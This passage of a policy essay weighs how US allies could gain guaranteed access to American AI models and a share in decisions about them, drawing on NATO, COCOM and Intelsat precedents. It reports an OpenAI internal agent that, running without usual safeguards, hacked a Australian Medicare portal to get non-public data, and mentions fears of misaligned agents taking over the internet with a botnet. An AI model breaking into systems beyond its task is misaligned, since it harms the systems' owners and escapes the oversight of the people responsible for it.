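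| Notice period | Yes, if it binds the government and has no emergency exception that officials can invoke |
| Treaty clause | Yes, if American law already suspends conflicting orders; otherwise it gets at most compensation later |
| Compute-for-access contract | No, though reserved machines could run another model |
| Weights on allied soil | Yes, if a German operator holds the keys and has permission to continue |

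A licence exemption for German citizens would have failed in June, because developers know roughly where their users are but not what citizenship they hold, as QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains. It would also have excluded a Syrian doctor at a German hospital. Lutnick's second letter handled this better by listing organisations and including their foreign employees. An allied exemption could copy that approach, but the developer would need a tested way to shut off all accounts except the listed ones.

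A compute-for-access contract does badly in this test because it is made with companies, and only Washington can promise not to interfere. The contract could still get the hospital a new model on the day of release at a fair price, which matters far more in an ordinary year than a promise from Washington.

None of the guarantees removes the need for a backup. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different producer governments, plus an open-weight model on local machines. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs US national security agencies to take similar precautions by using models from diverse suppliers and keeping operational control of their own systems.

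For the hospital, a listed exemption and a modest backup would probably be enough, and neither would be much of a burden on Washington. The ability to summarise patient records is of little use to an attacker, so officials would have no strong reason to refuse the exemption. An allied cyber agency would find the same exemption much harder to get, because the June order was meant to restrict the ability the agency needs most.

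## A share in decisions

A guarantee of access applies to models that American companies have already decided to build and sell. It gives an ally no influence over what they build next, how carefully they test it, when they release it or when Washington restricts it. Those decisions matter even to a country with uninterrupted access. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website, and a guarantee of access would not have protected Australia from that.

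The United States has shared decisions with its allies before, over nuclear weapons, exports to the Soviet bloc and communications satellites. The allies' share ranged from a right to hear about American plans to votes in the organisation that ran the technology.

### Joint testing and the Medicare breach

Britain gets unusually early access to American models. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their AI institutes would test models together, and late that year the institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Testers try to get a model to help with tasks such as hacking or designing a biological weapon. They compare results and report problems to the developer.

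The developer then decides what to change. It has good reason to listen, because releasing a model with a flaw that two governments have documented would be embarrassing and possibly much worse. But Britain cannot delay a release, and the developer can stop offering early access. Testing doesn't seem to have given Britain much influence with the US government either, since the June order on Anthropic's Fable 5 made no exception for British users.

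Tests before release also miss models that a company is only using internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament:

- **June 19:** An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
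- **August 12:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there notices the message until the next afternoon.
- **September 15:** Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability.
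- **September 19:** Nine days after the email, the news has reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He complained that the company took "way too long" to tell the government (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Albanese dated the breach to July 18, but the tabled documents give June 19, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also puts it in June. The agent took no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive".

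The delay lasted 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian government then took nine days to pass the message on. A legal duty to report within three days would have removed most of the 29-day delay, but only better monitoring inside OpenAI would have shortened the first 54 days. Australia also needed someone to monitor the inbox for such reports.

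OpenAI had the information, so an agreement with Washington would have helped only if it had obliged the company to report. Australia can create that duty itself. The government already plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could require prompt notice from any developer that does business in the country. Incidents on an ally's own territory may be the only subject on which it can get a right to information without American consent.

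### Nuclear consultation and the second key

In the early 1960s, NATO's European members hosted thousands of American nuclear weapons and had little say over when the United States would use them. Washington proposed a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, but the plan found too little support. In December 1966 NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group instead. There, defence ministers from every member except France, which chose to stay out, receive briefings on nuclear forces and discuss policy for their use.

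The American president still decides whether to fire an American nuclear weapon. In 1962, the United States and Britain promised to consult their allies first if time and circumstances allowed, but a nuclear war might not allow it. The allies had more influence on policy in peacetime, when there was time to argue. In the late 1970s, officials working under the group prepared a plan to station new American missiles in Europe. Ministers adopted the plan in 1979, along with an offer to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Several European governments needed that offer to win support at home.

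A similar group for AI could show allied ministers the results of classified tests and let them help write the criteria for restricting a model. The United States would still act alone in an emergency. Allies would gain only modest influence, but they had nothing like it in June. The United States would give up little beyond officials' time, though it would take on some risk of leaks.

Some allies also had physical control over part of a weapon. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a "dual-key" system. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could launch an armed missile alone. Its key gave Britain a veto over those 60 missiles but no say over the rest of the American arsenal. Britain accepted American cruise missiles in 1983 without a key of its own, partly because it would have had to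 buy the missiles to get one.

A direct copy of the dual-key system would not protect AI users from being cut off, because either government could switch off a model that needed both governments' approval to run. An ally that fears a cut-off would want a rule that both must agree to switch a model off, but that would be dangerous if the model had a serious flaw. The two governments could combine these rules. Either could suspend a model immediately, but after seven days both would have to agree to keep it suspended for a list of hospitals and public agencies. Listed users would then probably have regained Fable 5 on June 19 instead of July 1, unless their own government had also found the flaw alarming.

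### Vetoes in COCOM

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through COCOM, a committee in Paris. By the end, it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Members were not bound by a treaty, but agreed on lists of goods that they would all restrict and enforced the lists under their own laws.

COCOM made decisions unanimously, which gave each member two vetoes. Any government could stop the committee from adding an item to the common list or refuse another member's request for an exception to sell a listed item. For example, France could keep a machine tool off the list, and the United States could block a French sale of a tool already on it.

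Allies used the first veto to keep the lists shorter than Washington wanted, but the United States had other ways to get what it wanted:

- It kept a longer national list. Under its re-export rules, a European company that used American parts often needed permission from Washington even for a sale that COCOM allowed.
- A 1951 law threatened to end American aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, at a time when western Europe badly needed the money.
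- In 1987, after a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, members of Congress demanded sanctions. Congress imposed them the next year, and Japan had already tightened its export law.

The United States also lost some disputes. Britain dropped the stricter controls on China in 1957 despite American objections. In 1982 President Reagan banned foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia. COCOM had not agreed to the ban, and the British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

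The allies succeeded in 1982 because companies on their own soil could defy an American order, at least for a while. They would be in a weaker position over a model that runs on American servers, because they would have no local company to instruct. COCOM's voting rule also suggests that an allied veto over a shared list of restricted models would achieve little by itself, since the Commerce Department could still restrict a model by sending its developer a letter. To bind Washington, the veto would also have to cover decisions the United States makes alone, and the United States never accepted such a veto in COCOM.

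### Weighted votes in Intelsat

A country can use a veto to stop a decision, but not to get something built. US allies had a more active role in Intelsat, the organisation that created the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat shared out control.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Members put in capital, paid for what they used, and received a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Votes depended on usage, initially estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Later members could take no more than 17% in total, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

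That share let the United States block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so some of the support had to come from Europe. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts, launches and satellites. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions for two months but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

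The interim agreements provided for a permanent settlement, which members agreed in 1971 and which took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40%, however heavily the United States used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat by 1979. Intelsat's board could now settle an important question either with two-thirds of the weighted votes from at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors regardless of their weight. The United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

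To see how much the rule matters, suppose the United States holds 40% of the votes in a joint AI project and five allies hold 12% each:

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | All five allies support it, the US opposes it | Four allies support it, the US and one ally oppose it | Allies the US needs to pass its own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Passes, 60 to 40 | Fails, 48 to 52 | One |
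| Two-thirds | Fails, because 60 is too few | Fails | Three |
| Two-thirds, or all members but one | Passes, by five members to one | Fails | Three |

The same 40% can therefore block a decision or be outvoted, depending on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, the allies can win only if they all vote together, and Washington would presumably offer one of them something to vote differently.

It also matters what happens when a vote fails. Suppose the project uses the two-thirds rule and the United States wants to withdraw a model from members' hospitals. If withdrawal needs a vote, the United States must persuade three allies, and the model keeps running until it does. If the United States can withdraw the model first and the allies need a vote to restore it, their 60% of the vote is not enough. An ally negotiating such a project should probably care more about this default than about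 a few extra percentage points.

### Proposals for a jointly governed project

Several writers want governments to develop AGI (artificial general intelligence) together. Forethought defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns the Intelsat model into a detailed proposal, with draft treaty text. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. The proposal aims mainly to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

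Votes would depend on members' equity, and the United States would hold 52%. It could win any simple majority vote alone, so allies would have real influence only over questions that required a larger majority. The American share might still be worth accepting if those questions included releases, withdrawals and access to the weights.

Votes alone would not check the United States enough, so much of the check would have to come from how the model weights are held. Forethought's design spreads control over compute and weights among members. Members could do this by encrypting the weights and splitting the key into five parts, any three of which can unlock them. If the United States held two parts, it could neither use the model alone nor stop the other three members from using it. The protection is weaker once the model is running, because the machines then hold a decrypted copy and whoever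 controls the building might be able to take it. The members would need tamper-resistant hardware, their own inspectors on site, or complete copies in more than one country.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Work on narrower AI systems could continue, and signatories would share the benefits equitably. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and a global cap on computing power. The cap is meant to let the consortium's researchers work without racing a rival.

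Hausenloy and colleagues say that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible, which is the hardest part of the plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to hand over or end the work their investors are paying for. China would have to join or obey, because a consortium that slowed its own members while Chinese laboratories carried on would lose its purpose. If China joined, American allies would share control with it as well as with the United States.

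The United States had several reasons to share control of satellites. It wanted to beat the Soviet Union quickly in the contest for influence in developing countries, and imposing a system on those countries would have undermined that. It needed other countries' consent for ground stations and radio frequencies. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

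In some respects allies have more to offer in AI than they had in satellites. The United States needs Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines, and it would benefit from allied researchers, money and legitimacy. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to do that if its dominance in AI grows. AI also matters more militarily than communications satellites did, and private companies own nearly all of the relevant chips. Washington can also already sell to its allies and restrict them without giving anyone a vote.

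A joint project would become much more attractive to Washington if the United States decided to slow AI down. Any outside laboratory with enough chips could then undermine the slowdown, and offering other countries membership with votes would be one way to persuade them not to build projects of their own. Popa-Fabre and colleagues' partnership of "bridge powers" would be such a project, so allies could use the possibility of building it to negotiate a place in an American one.

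A looser alternative would keep development inside private companies and encourage investors in many countries to buy shares in them. That would spread the profits and give foreigners some votes. It would not protect foreign access to the technology, because shareholders cannot overrule an export order.

### Speed, leaks and who is left out

The first objection to shared control is that it is too slow for AI, which changes in months. COCOM could take years to review its lists. Intelsat was faster. Its interim agreements came two years after the American law that authorised negotiations, and it launched its first satellite eight months after that. It moved quickly by starting with a small group, leaving difficult questions for a later agreement and lowering the voting threshold after 60 days.

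Sixty days would still be far too long in an emergency, so the United States would need the power to suspend a model before the members vote on how long the suspension should last. Most decisions about AI are less urgent. Governments could take a month to decide the criteria for restricting models or the tests a developer must pass, and they would probably write better rules if they did.

Shared control also gives more people access to secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission during the Second World War and passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. But two Americans, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also passed details to the Soviets, and excluding the British would not have stopped them.

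Governments can reduce the risk by giving other countries a vote without giving them a copy of the model. Canada, for example, could vote on a model's release after reading the test results, without holding the weights. It would have less access than Intelsat's members, who could see all of Intelsat's technical data. American arms export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to get information from military satellite systems, and they would cause more trouble for an AI project with military uses. Forethought suggests giving full technical access to a few founding members and more limited access to the rest.

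That division would strengthen a third objection, that shared control may protect only rich democracies. Ryan thinks people should help write the rules they have to follow, and adds that a coalition that bases its authority on democracy weakens its claim to that authority when it excludes them.

Intelsat's history partly supports him. Washington kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. But Intelsat later opened to developing countries, and its permanent structure gave each country one vote in an assembly, although the board that ran the system kept weighted votes. Intelsat also had rules against price discrimination, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poorer customers paid less too.

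An AI project could copy these features and set a date for renegotiating its rules with new members. Kenya or Indonesia would then get fairer prices and a vote later, but the founders would already have made some of the most important choices. This objection is harder to answer than the ones about speed and leaks, because keeping the group small makes a quick agreement possible but also excludes most of the world.

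### Who speaks for allies on the pace of AI

The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of AI in bilateral talks that give US allies no seat. During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House said that this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Allies also cannot rely on the talks to make AI safer on their behalf, because within a week of the agreement President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

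Allies can influence a negotiation without taking part in it. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over medium-range missiles in the 1980s, American officials regularly consulted a special NATO group. Japan, which was not in NATO, objected to any deal that removed Soviet missiles from Europe but left some in Asia. The 1987 treaty eliminated them everywhere. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to agree, but Japan had at least put its concern on the American agenda. Allies could ask the United States for similar consultations on AI, and ask it to pass on any incident report from China that affects them.

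Allies would most need a share in decisions if the United States and China negotiated limits on AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement to halt the advance of dangerous AI, with a coalition led by those two countries. It would restrict large training runs and some research but preserve access to current, safe applications. A German hospital could keep the model it has, but Mistral in France would have to obey limits that France might have had little part in setting. The coalition would need allies' cooperation to verify what was happening in data centres outside the United States and China, which gives allies a reason to insist on helping to write the rules before they let inspectors in.

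American companies also tend to assume that the United States will lead. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not a single laboratory or company, should determine the pace of AI, and that the United States is particularly well placed to shape global governance. But even a democratic American process gives no vote to Australians affected by an OpenAI agent. Altman has proposed a forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as an American-led body that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. An ally might help write the standards but could lose access if it failed to meet them.

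Dario Amodei's plans to pace AI development give other democracies a slightly larger part, at least at first. The plans are separate from his coalition of democracies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

1. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents.
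2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted more time partly because he feared that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Allies would suffer from that as much as Americans. Slower progress would hurt them too, because their hospitals would wait longer for better models.

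In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the third step as the United States pursuing coordination with China while maintaining export controls, and leaves out the other democratic governments. This may be a shorter summary rather than a change of mind, and he still wants democratic governments to work with industry on the second step. But the essay's practical proposals are for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and the pace of frontier development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, places these proposals in a debate about what the new Democratic majorities in Congress might do from January.

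Amodei's position has a reasonable defence, since the frontier companies he wants to slow down in democratic countries are all American. Congress is the legislature that can bind them, and waiting for twenty governments could waste the time he hopes to gain. American law may also be slow to arrive. For now, the main federal arrangement is an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

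The EU has some power over models sold in Europe, but most allies would need a role inside the American system. Embedded evaluators may offer the best opportunity. Congress could reserve a few of these posts for staff from allied institutes and require the teams to report any incident abroad to the government concerned. A British or Japanese evaluator who could see what OpenAI's internal agents were doing might have alerted the Australian government in August. The companies would worry about their secrets, and American export law would also be an obstacle, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. The same bill would therefore have to exempt the evaluators from licensing, or the Commerce Department could end their access with a letter.
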